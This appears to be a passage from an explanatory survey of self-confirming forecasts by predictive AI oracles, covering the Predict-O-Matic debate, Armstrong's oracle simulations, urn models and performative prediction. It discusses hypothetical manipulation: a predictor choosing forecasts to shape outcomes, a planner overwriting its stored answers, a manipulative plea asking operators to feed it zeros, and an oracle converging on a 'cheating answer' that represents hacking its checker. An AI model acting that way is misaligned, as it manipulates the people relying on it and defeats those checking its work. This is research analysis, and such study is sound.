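where x stands for the forecast and y for the state of the world. A part of the system earns credit for any rise it causes by changing x, and loses nothing for a fall it causes by changing y. At x = 10 and y = 1, performance is just under 1. Switching y to −1 sends it down to −1,023. Moving x to −10 then brings it back to just under 1, for a credit of about 1,024, after which the part can switch y back and do it all again.

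Demski didn't particularly trust his own reasoning here. A machine that can affect the world only through its forecasts can't change the outcome without also changing its forecast, and it's unclear whether training could reward one and ignore the other.

### Sacrificing one answer for the next

*Partial Agency* (2019), the first essay in the series of the same name, argues that ordinary training discourages at least one kind of manipulation. Suppose a neural network could answer one question slightly worse than necessary to make a later question much easier. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network's internal numbers in whatever direction would have reduced the error on each example. It therefore discourages the worse answer to the first question. It also strengthens whatever produced the answer to the later question, but gives no special credit to the parts of the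 network that made that question easy.

Other parts of the network can benefit from easier later questions without sacrificing accuracy on earlier ones. Demski called them parasites, and he thought the same would happen in Bayesian learning, which keeps many hypotheses and gives more weight to those that assigned a high probability to what happened. In an invented example, a manipulative hypothesis assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer to the first question, while a rival assigns 0.8. Both assign 0.9 to the right answer to the second question, which the manipulation has made easy. Each pair of questions multiplies the rival's weight, relative to the manipulator's, by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so after ten pairs the ratio has grown about 110-fold. Eventually the manipulator has too little weight to affect the published answer, and the second question stops being easy.

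This works against a predictor that gives up accuracy now for accuracy later. But a self-confirming forecast makes no such sacrifice. It is accurate on the question people asked, so no rival can beat it by being more honest. Demski also allowed that training might produce a network containing a single structure that plans for itself. Parasites might lack the information to exploit its plan, in which case the structure would keep the benefit of its sacrifices. In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, imagined such a planner reducing its measured error by taking over the computer and overwriting the stored answers. Evan Hubinger, the researcher whose notion of "myopia" had prompted the essay, replied that training would more likely produce simpler goals, which don't require a model of the computer's memory.

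### Whether a predictor recognises itself

Two days after the parable appeared, John Maxwell argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that such a machine wouldn't make self-confirming forecasts by default. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply how it might go wrong. A machine-learning algorithm, he wrote, looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. Its model of the world might include a device called the Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but nothing would mark that device as the one making the forecast. Maxwell called this dualism, after the philosophical view that separates the mind from the physical world. He thought a machine would have an "ego" only if somebody wrote special code to give it one.

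He imagined a machine that models the whole world roughly and examines a part more closely when that part seems to matter for the forecast. When that part is the machine's own next forecast, it must simulate itself, and the simulated machine must do the same, without end. An endless loop would be useless, though not necessarily dangerous. If something interrupts the loop, the machine might fall back on a rough description, such as that the Predict-O-Matic has a history of gloomy prophecies that come true. It might then forecast more gloom because of that history, not because a gloomy forecast would confirm itself.

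Maxwell also replied to the engineer that a machine still working out its forecast can't use that forecast as an input, because this would require time travel. He gave the example of a stock analyst who thinks shares in Acme Corp are overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, so the shares will no longer be overvalued. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argued that looking for such a column is an extra step that a plain predictor doesn't take. He offered no guarantees for a machine that receives data about its own prediction process while it is predicting.

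Demski replied that a machine can have a good guess at its forecast before finishing it, since it may have become fairly predictable to itself. He also thought Maxwell might be equating "doesn't search for fixed points" with "doesn't make self-confirming forecasts". A machine that doesn't search for fixed points still has to publish a forecast when that forecast affects the outcome. It may drift to a fixed point anyway, or publish forecasts that never match their results.

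Hubinger disputed the dualism itself, arguing that training tends to favour simple models and that a dualist model wastes space. If the data contain enough about the predictor, the network has to form some model of it. A dualist network then stores the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its model of the predictor. A simpler network would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell called this shared machinery an ego.

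Maxwell suspected Hubinger of assuming his conclusion. He argued that a program doesn't automatically know its own code, just as people don't understand neurons merely because they have brains. He likened Hubinger's argument to claiming that a compression program should be able to shrink its own source code to almost nothing because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger replied that the analogy didn't fit, because training favours a short description of the model, not of the data. In a network like GPT-2, an early language model, he said, everything about how the model makes predictions is learned. He added that people have very good models of themselves, even if they may not have good models of their brains.

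Maxwell then proposed hiding some of a trained network's internal numbers and asking the network to predict them from the others. Maxwell said it would fail badly, even though the hidden numbers are part of the network itself. Hubinger agreed, but said that a network only needs to understand its own output, not its internal numbers. Maxwell thought this brought them close to agreement, since a network could find its own predictions easy to model without recognising itself as an entity, but Hubinger didn't think they agreed.

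Each of them had a point, but the dispute was about how a network stores knowledge about itself, which is a different question from how it picks a forecast. A network that used the same machinery for both purposes would still face Maxwell's endless loop. It could find a forecast that remains accurate once published, stop after a few rounds, or use a crude guess. A preference for simple models doesn't obviously favour the first option.

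### Training on the past and training on the results

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Maxwell's post, argued that self-recognition would arise on its own, because training keeps whatever predicts well, whether or not the model is dualist. If training happened to produce a model that could reason about its own effects and find fixed points, that model's predictions would come true, and training would favour it. Maxwell objected that this would happen only if the data used to measure the algorithm's error included those successes.

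Finnveden then realised that he and Maxwell had been imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell meant offline training, on situations and outcomes that engineers collected beforehand. Finnveden meant online training, where the machine makes forecasts about the real world and learns from what happens next. Finnveden agreed with Maxwell about the offline case. Maxwell accepted that the online case was different, but said it was closer to reinforcement learning and wasn't the design he had meant.

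Their agreement settled the most important practical point in the exchange. If a training set records that a bank failed, the model's forecast can't change that outcome. There is one right answer, and the model can get closer to it only by describing the bank better. The response function doesn't affect the score, so training can't reward a model for exploiting it. Wei Dai had similarly stated that self-confirming forecasts can't arise during training if only an automatic program receives the oracle's output and compares it with the recorded answer, and the oracle can't tamper with that program.

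Training has not pushed the model toward fixed points or away from them, so it is unclear what the model will do once people read its forecasts. The same is true of the oracle in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*.

Finnveden also pointed out that engineers could easily cross from one kind of training to the other. They might have the machine forecast next month's events, correct it when the month is over, and think of this as ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. But if the forecasts influence the events, a question can have any number of correct answers instead of one, and the machine's output becomes more like an action.

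The result of online training depends on how the algorithm changes the model. Finnveden was fairly confident that an algorithm would end up at a fixed point, given enough time, if it made random changes in proportion to its error until something worked. The changes would get smaller as the forecasts came closer to their results. He found gradient descent harder to think about, because it calculates each step as if the model's forecasts had no effect on the data.

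In the bank example, gradient descent with small enough steps would lower a forecast of 30% to the fixed point at 10%, much like the newspaper that kept printing the probability its last forecast had produced. The algorithm never compares 10% with 90% or calculates that a lower forecast will make runs rarer. It follows a target that its own forecasts keep moving. Demski drew a similar distinction in his notes on the parable. On fixed data, a small enough step of gradient descent improves the model on average. In online training, each step relies on the future resembling the past, which it may not. In 2023 researchers again examined when gradients that ignore a forecast's influence lead to fixed points.

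Finnveden's claim that online training selects for models that *look for* fixed points is stronger than the example requires. A model that doesn't account for anyone reading its forecasts can reach a fixed point if its trainers keep correcting it. The result is the same for the depositors, but a model that only follows its corrections wouldn't jump to a forecast as remote as Armstrong's SUPERINT.

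### Fixed points that nobody looked for

Demski had asked Maxwell what would count as the machine going wrong. A machine might make self-confirming forecasts strategically, to reduce its error, or it might just tend to make them. It might also upset the self-confirming beliefs that society already relies on, such as the belief that money will keep its value, which is true because everyone holds it.

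To show how blurred the line between choosing and drifting is, he described a person who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and often does what it predicts if they can see how. The first predictions describe the person's ordinary behaviour but also make it a little more regular. The machine learns this more regular pattern, especially the predictions that worked best as suggestions, and its next predictions make the person more regular still, until the two reach a fixed point that neither was searching for.

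As an invented example, suppose the person has tea on 60% of mornings and coffee on the rest. The machine announces the likelier drink, and the person follows the announcement half the time and habit the other half. Tea then makes up 80% of mornings. If each new rate becomes the habit, the figure rises to 90%, then 95%. If the machine had instead started with a short, unrepresentative record and announced coffee, coffee would have risen from 40% of mornings to 70%, then 85%, and the machine would have seemed just as accurate. Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, gave a simple mathematical model of a learner that drifts in this way even though it does not model the effect of its predictions on outcomes.

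Demski added that a capable machine might predict part of this process and skip ahead. Much of the movement towards a fixed point would then happen in the machine's calculations rather than in the world. That makes it hard to say that the machine isn't searching for fixed points at all, although the process is not an exhaustive search and comes with much weaker guarantees.

Maxwell conceded a good deal in his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), describing three ways a dualist machine could reach self-confirming forecasts.

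One is belief in an infallible predictor. The machine might roughly describe the Predict-O-Matic as something nobody understands but whose predictions always come true. Suppose the machine drafts a forecast in which the Predict-O-Matic announces X, then works out that announcing X would lead to X′ instead. The draft now contains a false prediction by a predictor that is never wrong, so the machine changes the announcement to X′. But announcing X′ would lead to X″, and the revisions continue until the announcement and the outcome match. The same would happen with any other forecaster that had this reputation, so making the machine ignorant of its own existence wouldn't help.

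When a commenter asked him to spell this out, Maxwell became less sure. He described a machine that writes a story about the future and keeps revising it to make it more plausible. In the story, an important person consults a trusted predictor and acts on its answer. Changing the answer to match the ending makes the story more plausible in one respect, but it may make the ending less plausible, because the person would have acted differently on the new answer. The revisions might therefore not converge, and with the central bank's rule they couldn't, because no forecast matches the result it produces. Maxwell still thought that stories with a self-confirming forecast would be among the most plausible, so a good enough search would tend to find them. His example was a machine that follows a million versions of the story at once, each with a different answer from the trusted predictor, and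 discards every version in which the answer turns out to be false, leaving only self-confirming answers.

Another way is through nested simulation. Maxwell returned to the machine that simulates itself and supposed that it underestimates its own computing power, so it runs a smaller copy, which runs a smaller copy still. Eventually one of the copies runs out of resources and crashes. The copy above it predicts what will happen when no forecast appears. The next copy up predicts what will happen when people read that prediction, and so on to the top. Each layer applies the response function once. For the bank with a 20% chance of a run when there is no forecast, the successive predictions would be 20%, 15.8%, 12.9% and 11.3%, approaching the fixed point at 10%. A machine with few layers would publish a forecast that is close to self-confirming but not exactly so.

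The remaining way is repeated questioning, which requires nothing so strange. After each answer, the machine receives fresh data about the world, including its own latest prediction. Its operators, puzzled that the answer has changed, keep asking until it stops changing, which means that the machine has reached a fixed point. Two machines that have no model of themselves could do the same if each received the other's predictions. As with the person who follows predictions, a machine might predict the whole sequence and give the final answer at once. Maxwell's one consolation was that a detailed enough forecast would show the sequence unfolding, so the operators could still avoid it. He suggested asking what would happen if everyone ignored the machine's predictions.

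Repeated questioning also makes the agreement about offline training less reassuring. Even if a model finished training long ago on data it couldn't affect, the loop can run through the information people give it in use, without any change to the model.

### The metal box

Maxwell gave the prize, with $10 added because he was late, to a commenter called Bunthut. Bunthut supposed that the machine has a rough description of itself, in which the metal box on the desk always makes the self-confirming prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. (Paperclips are the stock example in AI alignment of a pointless goal.) Someone asks the machine how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how much effort the person puts into protecting the records, which depends on what the box tells them. To predict what the box will say, the machine finds the self-confirming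 probabilities and works out which would lead to the most paperclips. People with unsafe digital records keep more on paper and use more paperclips, so the machine predicts that the box will announce the lowest self-confirming probability. That probability is the correct answer because announcing it will make it true. The machine therefore announces it, which is what its description predicts the box will do.

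This avoids the problem Maxwell raised about time travel, because the machine never needs to see its finished forecast or simulate itself in detail. A one-line description is enough, and it is accurate because the machine relies on it. The machine's only goal is to give the right answer, not to make paperclips, but it has a mistaken theory that its own behaviour makes true.

Bunthut didn't explain how the machine would arrive at such an odd theory. Paperclips seem an unlikely starting point, and a theory that the box always makes the *kindest* self-confirming prophecy would work equally well. Whichever theory the machine holds, it will publish forecasts that fit the theory and come true, so its accuracy will never give it a reason to switch to the other. The intern had said that the machine would have to choose among self-confirming answers somehow, and here the choice depends on an accident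 in its early beliefs.

The case shows that a machine can make self-confirming forecasts without recognising itself, which was the subject of Maxwell's prize. It doesn't show that an ordinary trained network would do this, because it assumes a machine that can find fixed points, if only in its model of the box. It also requires at least two self-confirming answers, because if the response function has only one, both theories lead to the same forecast.

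### Predictors that look ahead

*Self Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (Steven Byrnes, 2019) examines the problem in self-supervised learning, in which engineers hide parts of a file and train a system to fill them in. Language models learn this way when they predict the next word of a text. In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes had hoped that such systems could, under certain constraints, become safe and unambitious oracles. His later post, which he labelled as brainstorming, examines interactive training, in which a system's outputs or internal states affect the data it receives next. Language models in 2019 read documents that engineers had already downloaded, in an order fixed beforehand, so their guesses couldn't affect the data they received next.

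Byrnes expected people to build interactive systems deliberately. They might ask a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...", and then give it journal articles about whatever material it names. Suppose the candidates are pyrite and hematite, and the articles about pyrite are confusing while those about hematite are clear. To fill a gap well, a system may have to take into account what comes after it, just as choosing between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. It might therefore consider each answer together with the articles that would follow, and pick hematite because the clear articles make a more plausible story. The system would then have chosen its answer partly because of the data it would receive as a result.

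A commenter objected that this would be a mistake in the system's own terms, because an article about pyrite is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", however hard it is to guess the wording. Suppose pyrite has a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4, and the most likely single article has a probability of 0.001 after "pyrite" and 0.01 after "hematite". The most likely answer and article together then have a probability of 0.0006 for pyrite and 0.004 for hematite, so a system that picks the most likely pair will answer hematite. But the probabilities of all possible articles after either answer add up to one, so a system that adds up the pairs for each answer gets 0.6 and 0.4 again. The commenter thought that ordinary language models already avoid the mistake if their users sample words from the model's probabilities instead of searching for the most likely sequence. Byrnes agreed that the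 reasoning was illogical, but expected that future systems might use rough shortcuts and make the same error as people, who often judge a detailed story by how coherent it seems.

In his other example, an accidental interaction, a system that is supposed to complete a news report instead prints a plea for help, claiming that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer unless its operators feed it zeros. The plea is a poor prediction of the next few words, but if the operators might comply, it could be followed by an endless row of zeros, which is very easy to predict. Suppose the plea has one chance in a million of being the right text and one chance in ten of producing the zeros. The plea followed by the zeros then has a probability of about one in ten million. An ordinary report of fifty words, each with a probability of one in ten, has a probability of 1 in 10^50. A system that compares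 the probabilities of complete texts would choose the plea, which is about 10^43 times as likely.

The same commenter argued that gradient descent wouldn't teach a system to do this. If the system predicts that the EU will pass potato laws and the actual text is about corn laws, the update makes "corn" more likely and "potato" less likely. The plea also makes the immediate prediction worse, so the update makes the plea less likely, and the easily predicted zeros that follow don't make up for that. A system in an interactive environment would still approach a fixed point, but it would be the first one it reached, not the one with the lowest error. This is close to Demski's argument about sacrificing one answer for the next, and it has the same limit, because it concerns only what training rewards.

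Byrnes replied that manipulation could appear even if training didn't reward it. Even a system that learns only from its errors on the next word benefits from recognising the wider context. A viewer who realises that a commercial break has started can predict the next frame much better, and also knows roughly what to expect over the next few minutes. Suppose the system predicts that one word is likely and a later event is unlikely, and then learns that the word would cause the event. It should raise its estimate of the event. If it lowers its estimate of the word instead, it has chosen its output because of the consequences. Byrnes thought a system would usually make the right correction, but he saw no way to guarantee it.

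Another participant remained unconvinced that strategic behaviour would bring any reward. A system that learns only to predict each word from the words before it gains nothing by looking ahead, though one that fills gaps in the middle of a text might. Whether it does would depend on the algorithm, and nobody in these exchanges had run one to find out. Byrnes asked his readers, as a homework problem, to find out under exactly what conditions, if any, language models behave this way, and to prove the answer by experiment.

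## Small models of a predictor that learns from its own effects

Byrnes wanted an experiment on language models. Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy had worked through much simpler cases, in which a forecast is one number or one of two letters and the author writes down the response function in advance. These models show where a particular learning rule ends up for a given reaction, which Finnveden and Maxwell had been arguing about without numbers. The models can't show how people would react to an oracle, because the author has invented the reaction.

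### An oracle that only looks back

In 2018 another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, asked Armstrong whether ordinary machine learning might work as well as his design for an oracle that earns rewards only when nobody reads its answers. Ordinary machine learning fits a function to past situations and their outcomes, then applies that function to the next situation. Armstrong called such a system a backwards-facing oracle, to distinguish it from one that looks ahead and picks the forecast it predicts will score best.

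Suppose the situations contain no useful information and the oracle minimises squared error. The best fit to the past is then a constant, the average of all outcomes so far. The oracle publishes this average, people react, and the new outcome shifts the average a little. Armstrong expected the forecasts to settle at a fixed point if the response function is continuous and outcomes stay within bounds.

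Which fixed point an oracle reaches has little to do with how accurate its forecasts would be there. One of Armstrong's examples is f(x) = x², which has fixed points at 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.9 produces an outcome of 0.81, which pulls the average down, away from 1. The oracle goes to 0 even if outcomes near 0 are noisy and outcomes at 1 are perfectly predictable, so that a forecast of 1 would score better. Another example, f(x) = 1.5x − x³, has fixed points at 0 and at about 0.71 and −0.71. The forecasts end up at one of the outer two, and which one depends mostly on the early data. Armstrong thought there might be a very weak tendency towards the less noisy of the two, since a large random error can push the average too far from a fixed point for it to return.

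With the same function, such an oracle can learn a false theory. Suppose its early records happen to show high outcomes in even-numbered hours and low ones in odd-numbered hours, though the hour has no effect on anything. If the oracle learns this pattern and forecasts 0.71 in even hours and −0.71 in odd ones, every forecast comes true. A newspaper could make the same mistake about two towns whose depositors are exactly alike. If a few early accidents lead it to forecast a 10% chance of a bank run in one town and 90% in the other, its later records will seem to confirm that people in the second town are more nervous. The error persists because the newspaper doesn't consider its own forecasts as a possible explanation for the difference. Armstrong thought that a varied environment could fill the oracle with false theories like this and leave it unable to fit a single function to its data,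 even when the true causes were simple enough for a system that kept track of its own forecasts to learn.

Armstrong at first considered the design fairly safe from manipulation that looks deliberate. He argued that a forecast encoding a program, along with a convincing message asking people to run it, could be a fixed point, but that gradual averaging would almost never reach it because, as with SUPERINT, similar forecasts don't come close to confirming themselves. A commenter replied that a more capable system might infer that such a forecast exists even if nothing in its past data came close to it. Armstrong later withdrew his argument because he had come to believe that there are more gradual routes to manipulation and that every self-confirming oracle has problems.

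### Which fixed points attract

Nearby forecasts move toward some fixed points and away from others, depending on the slope of f at the fixed point. Which slopes make forecasts converge depends on how much of the past the predictor uses.

Let the slope at a fixed point be s. A forecast that is a small amount e above the fixed point leads to an outcome that differs from it by about s × e. If the predictor publishes the latest outcome as its next forecast, each round multiplies the error by about s, so the error shrinks only when s is between −1 and 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner study the general version of this procedure, called repeated risk minimization, which refits a model to the data that its last deployment produced.

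A predictor that averages all past outcomes moves more cautiously. If the average of n outcomes is off by e, the next outcome changes the error to

e × (1 − (1 − s)/(n + 1))

For any s below 1, this factor is less than 1. A strongly negative slope can make the early forecasts overshoot, but the overshooting eventually stops because each new outcome counts for less as the record grows. Averaging therefore converges for any slope below 1, however negative. Multiplying the factors over many rounds shows that, ignoring random noise, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(s − 1).

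The function f(x) = 4x(1 − x) shows the difference. It has fixed points at 0 and 0.75, with slopes of 4 and −2, and Armstrong gave it as an example with no attracting fixed point, on which a backwards-facing oracle might never settle. If the oracle starts at 0.3 and always publishes the latest outcome, its forecasts do fail to settle, running 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09, 0.32 with no apparent pattern. But the oracle he had described publishes the average of all outcomes so far, and from the same start its forecasts are 0.84, 0.69, 0.745 and 0.749, approaching 0.75.

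Probability theorists have studied the averaging rule for decades, usually as an urn of coloured balls. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes an urn in which the chance of adding a red ball is f(x) when the share of red balls is x. A newspaper that publishes the share of past banks that suffered a run follows the same process if depositors always respond according to the same f. Where f crosses the diagonal from above to below, as it does when its slope is less than 1, the share has a positive chance of settling. Where f crosses from below to above, the probability of settling is zero, provided there is some noise on both sides to dislodge the share. In one of Pemantle's examples, the colour of each new ball is the majority colour among three draws from the urn. An even split is a fixed point, but the slope of f there is 1.5, and the urn always tends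 towards a single colour.

The bank formula at the start of this account has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at 10%, 60% and 90%, so averaged forecasts won't settle at 60% either. But the starting forecast no longer determines whether they settle at 10% or 90%. If the newspaper starts at 50% and then prints the share of banks that have failed so far, a couple of early failures can push the forecast above 60%, and from there it may climb to 90%.

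Averaging even stops the swings between 0% and 100% in the example where the central bank steps in at 50%. If the newspaper starts at 0% and then publishes the average of the outcomes so far, it prints 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43%, and so on towards 50%. As with the coin toss between 49.9% and 50.1%, the forecasts are right only on average.

A long memory can thus make forecasts settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports a similar effect for trained models, which converge better when retraining draws on data saved from earlier deployments. The forecasts may still take a long time to settle, or settle somewhere undesirable.

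### Four oracles in one invented world

Armstrong later wrote a simulation to compare a predictor that ignores its influence with three other designs. In each turn an oracle forecasts a number x from −5 to 5, and the outcome is f(x) plus random noise. The response function has three pieces:

f(x) = 2x + 2 for x up to −1

f(x) = x + 1 for x from −1 to 1

f(x) = −x²/2 + 19x/6 − 2/3 for x above 1

The standard deviation of the noise is 0 for forecasts below −2.5, 1 for forecasts from there up to 1, and x itself for higher forecasts. The oracle's loss is its squared error, so its average loss is (x − f(x))² plus the variance of the noise. At the two fixed points, the average loss is just the variance, which is 1 at −2 and 16 at 4. The best legitimate forecast, −2.5, isn't a fixed point. It leads to an outcome of −3 with no noise, so the loss is 0.25. Armstrong also put a cheating answer with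 zero loss in a tiny region around 2.5, to represent hacking the system or tricking the person who checks the result.

Each oracle ran for 10,000 turns, and Armstrong reported results from 1,000 runs for the two whose destination varied.

| Oracle | How it forecasts | Where it ends | Expected loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | Publishes the average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
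| 11 options | Tries the whole numbers for 1,000 turns, then repeats the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 at either |
| 101 options | Does the same in steps of 0.1 | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Learns from erased answers | Publishes the average outcome of turns on which its answer was erased | 1 | 1 on erased turns |

When the oracle ignores its influence, its forecasts move away from the fixed point at −2, because the slope there is 2, and towards the one at 4, where the slope is −5/6. A run that starts above −2 usually reaches 4. One that starts below −2 usually falls to −5, the edge of the permitted range, where the outcome is −8 and every forecast is 3 too high. Without that limit, the forecasts would keep falling and the loss would keep growing. If Armstrong drew the starting forecasts evenly from the range, 30% of them were below −2, which would account for nearly all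 of the 30.7%.

Learning made the oracle worse, as its average loss was higher after it had settled than in the early turns. For example, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 2, but the outcome is 1 on average, so the oracle raises its forecast towards values where outcomes are increasingly hard to predict. Each revision is a sensible response to the last error, but the oracle cannot detect that its revisions are increasing the noise.

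Armstrong added in a footnote that with a steeper parabola, the forecasts would not have converged to 4 and the oracle would have behaved chaotically. This is the same mistake as with f(x) = 4x(1 − x). A slope below −1 at 4 would drive the forecasts away from it if the oracle published the latest outcome, but this oracle publishes an average. Suppose the slope at 4 were −2 and the average stood at 4.1 after 100 outcomes. The next outcome would be about 3.8, well past the fixed point, but it would move the average only to 4.097. A very steep curve might still push some early forecasts to the far side of −2, because each outcome changes the average more when there are few of them.

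The oracles with 11 and 101 options try each option in turn, record the losses, and then keep using the option that scored best. They do respond to the effects of their forecasts, though they have no model of how those effects come about. With 11 options, −2 and −3 tie only because of the particular numbers used. At −3 the outcome is always exactly −4, so the loss is 1 every time. At −2 the forecast is right on average, but noise produces an average loss of 1. Each option gets about 91 trials, and the oracle chooses −2 if its average loss in those trials happens to fall below 1. The self-confirming forecast is therefore expected to score no better than one that is always wrong by 1.

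With 101 options, the oracle can answer −2.5, which works better for it than any whole number. It can also give the cheating answer, 2.5, and after the trial period it does so on every turn. The shorter list was safe only because the cheating answer wasn't a whole number. If Armstrong had put it at 3, the oracle with 11 options would have cheated just as reliably. A short list therefore only makes it less likely that a cheating answer is among the options. If one possible answer in a thousand is a cheat, and the options are in effect picked at random, a list of 11 contains a cheat about 1% of the time and a list of 101 nearly 10%.

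On a tenth of the turns, the program publishes 0 in place of the last oracle's answer, and the oracle learns only from those turns. Because f(0) = 1, its estimate quickly goes to 1. Cheating with an answer of 2.5 can't help it, because the answer has no effect when the program replaces it with 0. Armstrong gave the oracle's loss as (x − 1)², which falls to zero, but this leaves out the noise. The outcome after a published 0 has a variance of 1, so the expected squared error is (x − 1)² + 1, which never falls below 1. Including the constant doesn't change where the oracle settles, but it does change the comparison with the others, because the oracle with 11 options also reaches a loss of 1.

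When people see the predictor's forecast of 1, the outcome averages 2. Armstrong warned that the forecast should be read as an estimate of what would have happened after an erasure. In this program, an erasure publishes a zero, so the outcome after an erasure is f(0), not the baseline outcome.

### A forecast that is right 99% of the time

Armstrong's averaging oracle is a simple statistical rule. In a comment on John Maxwell's essay about dualist machines, Kosoy asked what a Bayesian learner would do if it did not know that its predictions affect anything.

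Kosoy first considered what form the prediction should take. If someone asks the machine for the next American president's inauguration speech, it could print the single most likely speech, but every particular speech is so improbable that the likeliest one may be quite untypical. It cannot list the probability of every possible speech, because there are too many. Kosoy thought the sensible choice was to draw one speech at random according to the machine's probabilities. This creates a feedback loop. The more probability the machine assigns to a self-fulfilling hypothesis, the more often it draws that hypothesis's predictions, and each time one comes true, the machine gains evidence for the hypothesis.

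Her model reduces this to two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine treats every round as independent and A's probability as fixed, and it estimates that probability from the results. Kosoy claimed that the machine will eventually always predict B if its initial beliefs give some weight to every interval of possible values for that probability.

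Suppose that in the long run the machine predicts A in a share q of rounds. A then happens in a share 0.99q of all rounds. But a Bayesian learner of this kind comes to predict A about as often as A has happened, so q must equal 0.99q, which is true only if q = 0. In the terms used for the urn, the response function is f(q) = 0.99q, with a single fixed point at zero. The share falls toward zero because A keeps happening slightly less often than the machine predicted, not because the machine has inferred that B is the safer prediction.

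Kosoy described the limit but not how quickly the process approaches it. The slope here is 0.99, so by the formula for averaging, the share of A predictions should fall roughly as n^(−0.01), where n is the number of rounds. Janson (2024) analyses the same process as an urn in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns*. Drawing a white ball adds another white ball with probability p and a black one otherwise, while drawing a black ball always adds a black one. White stands for A, black for B, and p is 0.99. Starting with one ball of each colour corresponds to a learner that initially considers every probability of A equally likely. Janson proves that the number of white balls grows as n^p times a random factor, so their share does fall as n^(−0.01), and he gives a formula for the mean.

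Neither Kosoy nor Janson published the following figures, which are calculated from that formula. The expected share of A predictions after n rounds is about 0.505 × n^(−0.01), which is 44% after a million rounds and 38% after a trillion. For a machine that had made one prediction every second since the Big Bang, it would still be about a third. Halving the expected share requires 2^100, or about 10^30, times as many rounds.

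These are averages, and single machines differ widely. After a million rounds the standard deviation is about 26 percentage points, so one machine may predict mostly A and another mostly B, depending on how their first few dozen rounds went. If predicting A always produced A, this would be Pólya's original urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. As Pemantle explains, the share of each colour then settles on a random value, and if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Kosoy's machine differs from that urn by 1% in one of its two rules. This changes the limit completely but hardly changes the behaviour over any period that anyone could observe, so an engineer watching the machine would think it had settled on an arbitrary mixture of A and B.

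The machine is slow because it averages over its whole past. If it instead discarded its records and refitted itself each time to a large new batch of outcomes, it would on average cut its share of A predictions by 1% with every refit. The table compares the two methods for different chances that a prediction of A comes true.

| Chance that a prediction of A comes true | Growth in rounds needed to halve A's expected share, learning from all past data | Refits needed to halve it, learning from the latest batch |
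|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 1 |
| 90% | 1,024 times | 7 |
| 99% | about 10^30 times | 69 |

So the long memory that stopped forecasts from swinging also makes them extremely slow to move away from a prediction that nearly confirms itself. Kosoy argued that realistic algorithms must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense and would probably show the same dynamics. The direction of the drift may be the same, but its speed depends on how an algorithm weighs old data against new. Two algorithms with the same limit could therefore behave quite differently for as long as people used them.

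Even a small share of data that the machine hasn't influenced can move the limit far from zero. Suppose that nobody sees the prediction in 1% of rounds, and that A then happens half the time. If the machine learns from all the rounds together, q must equal 0.99 × 0.99q + 0.01 × 0.5, which gives 25%. If nobody sees the prediction in 10% of rounds, q is 46%. Similarly, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilise the training loop when language models train on machine-written text.

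### What invented response functions can settle

Armstrong's simulation is a counterexample to the claim that a predictor trained for accuracy will at least end up accurate. His averaging oracle could make forecasts with a loss of 1 or less, but it settles on one with a loss of 16.

The frequencies depend on the numbers Armstrong chose. The oracle went to 4 in 69.3% of runs because 70% of the possible starting points in his range are above −2, and a range from −2 to 5 would have sent it there nearly every time. The loss of 16 also follows from his choices. If he had made outcomes near 4 perfectly regular, the oracle would have reached the same forecast with no loss, and the simulation would have looked like an argument for ignoring one's influence. With different numbers, the averaging rule would still follow the slope of f and be almost unaffected by the noise.

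Both authors also keep the response function fixed. In Armstrong's world, the outcome depends only on the current forecast, not on earlier ones. An oracle stuck at −5 gives a forecast that is too high by 3 thousands of times in a row, and its readers keep reacting the same way. Real readers would learn to correct for the error or stop reading. Depositors who had seen the newspaper wrongly predict a dozen bank runs would not respond to the thirteenth prediction as they did to the first. The assumption that readers never learn about the predictor is most plausible when its forecasts are nearly right, because readers then have little reason to change how they react.

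Searching is also much easier here than it would be for an oracle that writes text. Trying all 101 options takes about ten turns per option. An oracle could not try every possible paragraph, so to find a cheating one it would need to generalise from those it had tried, and neither model includes a way to do this. The models are most useful for simple numerical forecasts that a system updates regularly, such as prices, traffic or demand. For those, someone could estimate the slope of f by varying the published forecast slightly and recording what follows, and could determine from the system's design how quickly it forgets.

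## Performative prediction and what retraining converges to

Armstrong and Kosoy each invented one reaction to predictions and worked out how a learning rule would behave under it. In February 2020, four months after the Predict-O-Matic debate, the machine-learning researchers Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, with Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, published results that hold for whole classes of reactions. Their framework, performative prediction, covers any model whose deployment changes the data used to evaluate it. Their first example is a bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

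### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When an institution uses the model, people react, and the resulting data have a distribution D(θ). This map from models to data plays the same role as the response function but is more general, because it covers a model's effect on who applies for a loan as well as on who repays it. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map stays the same over time, so using the same model twice produces data with the same distribution.

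Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

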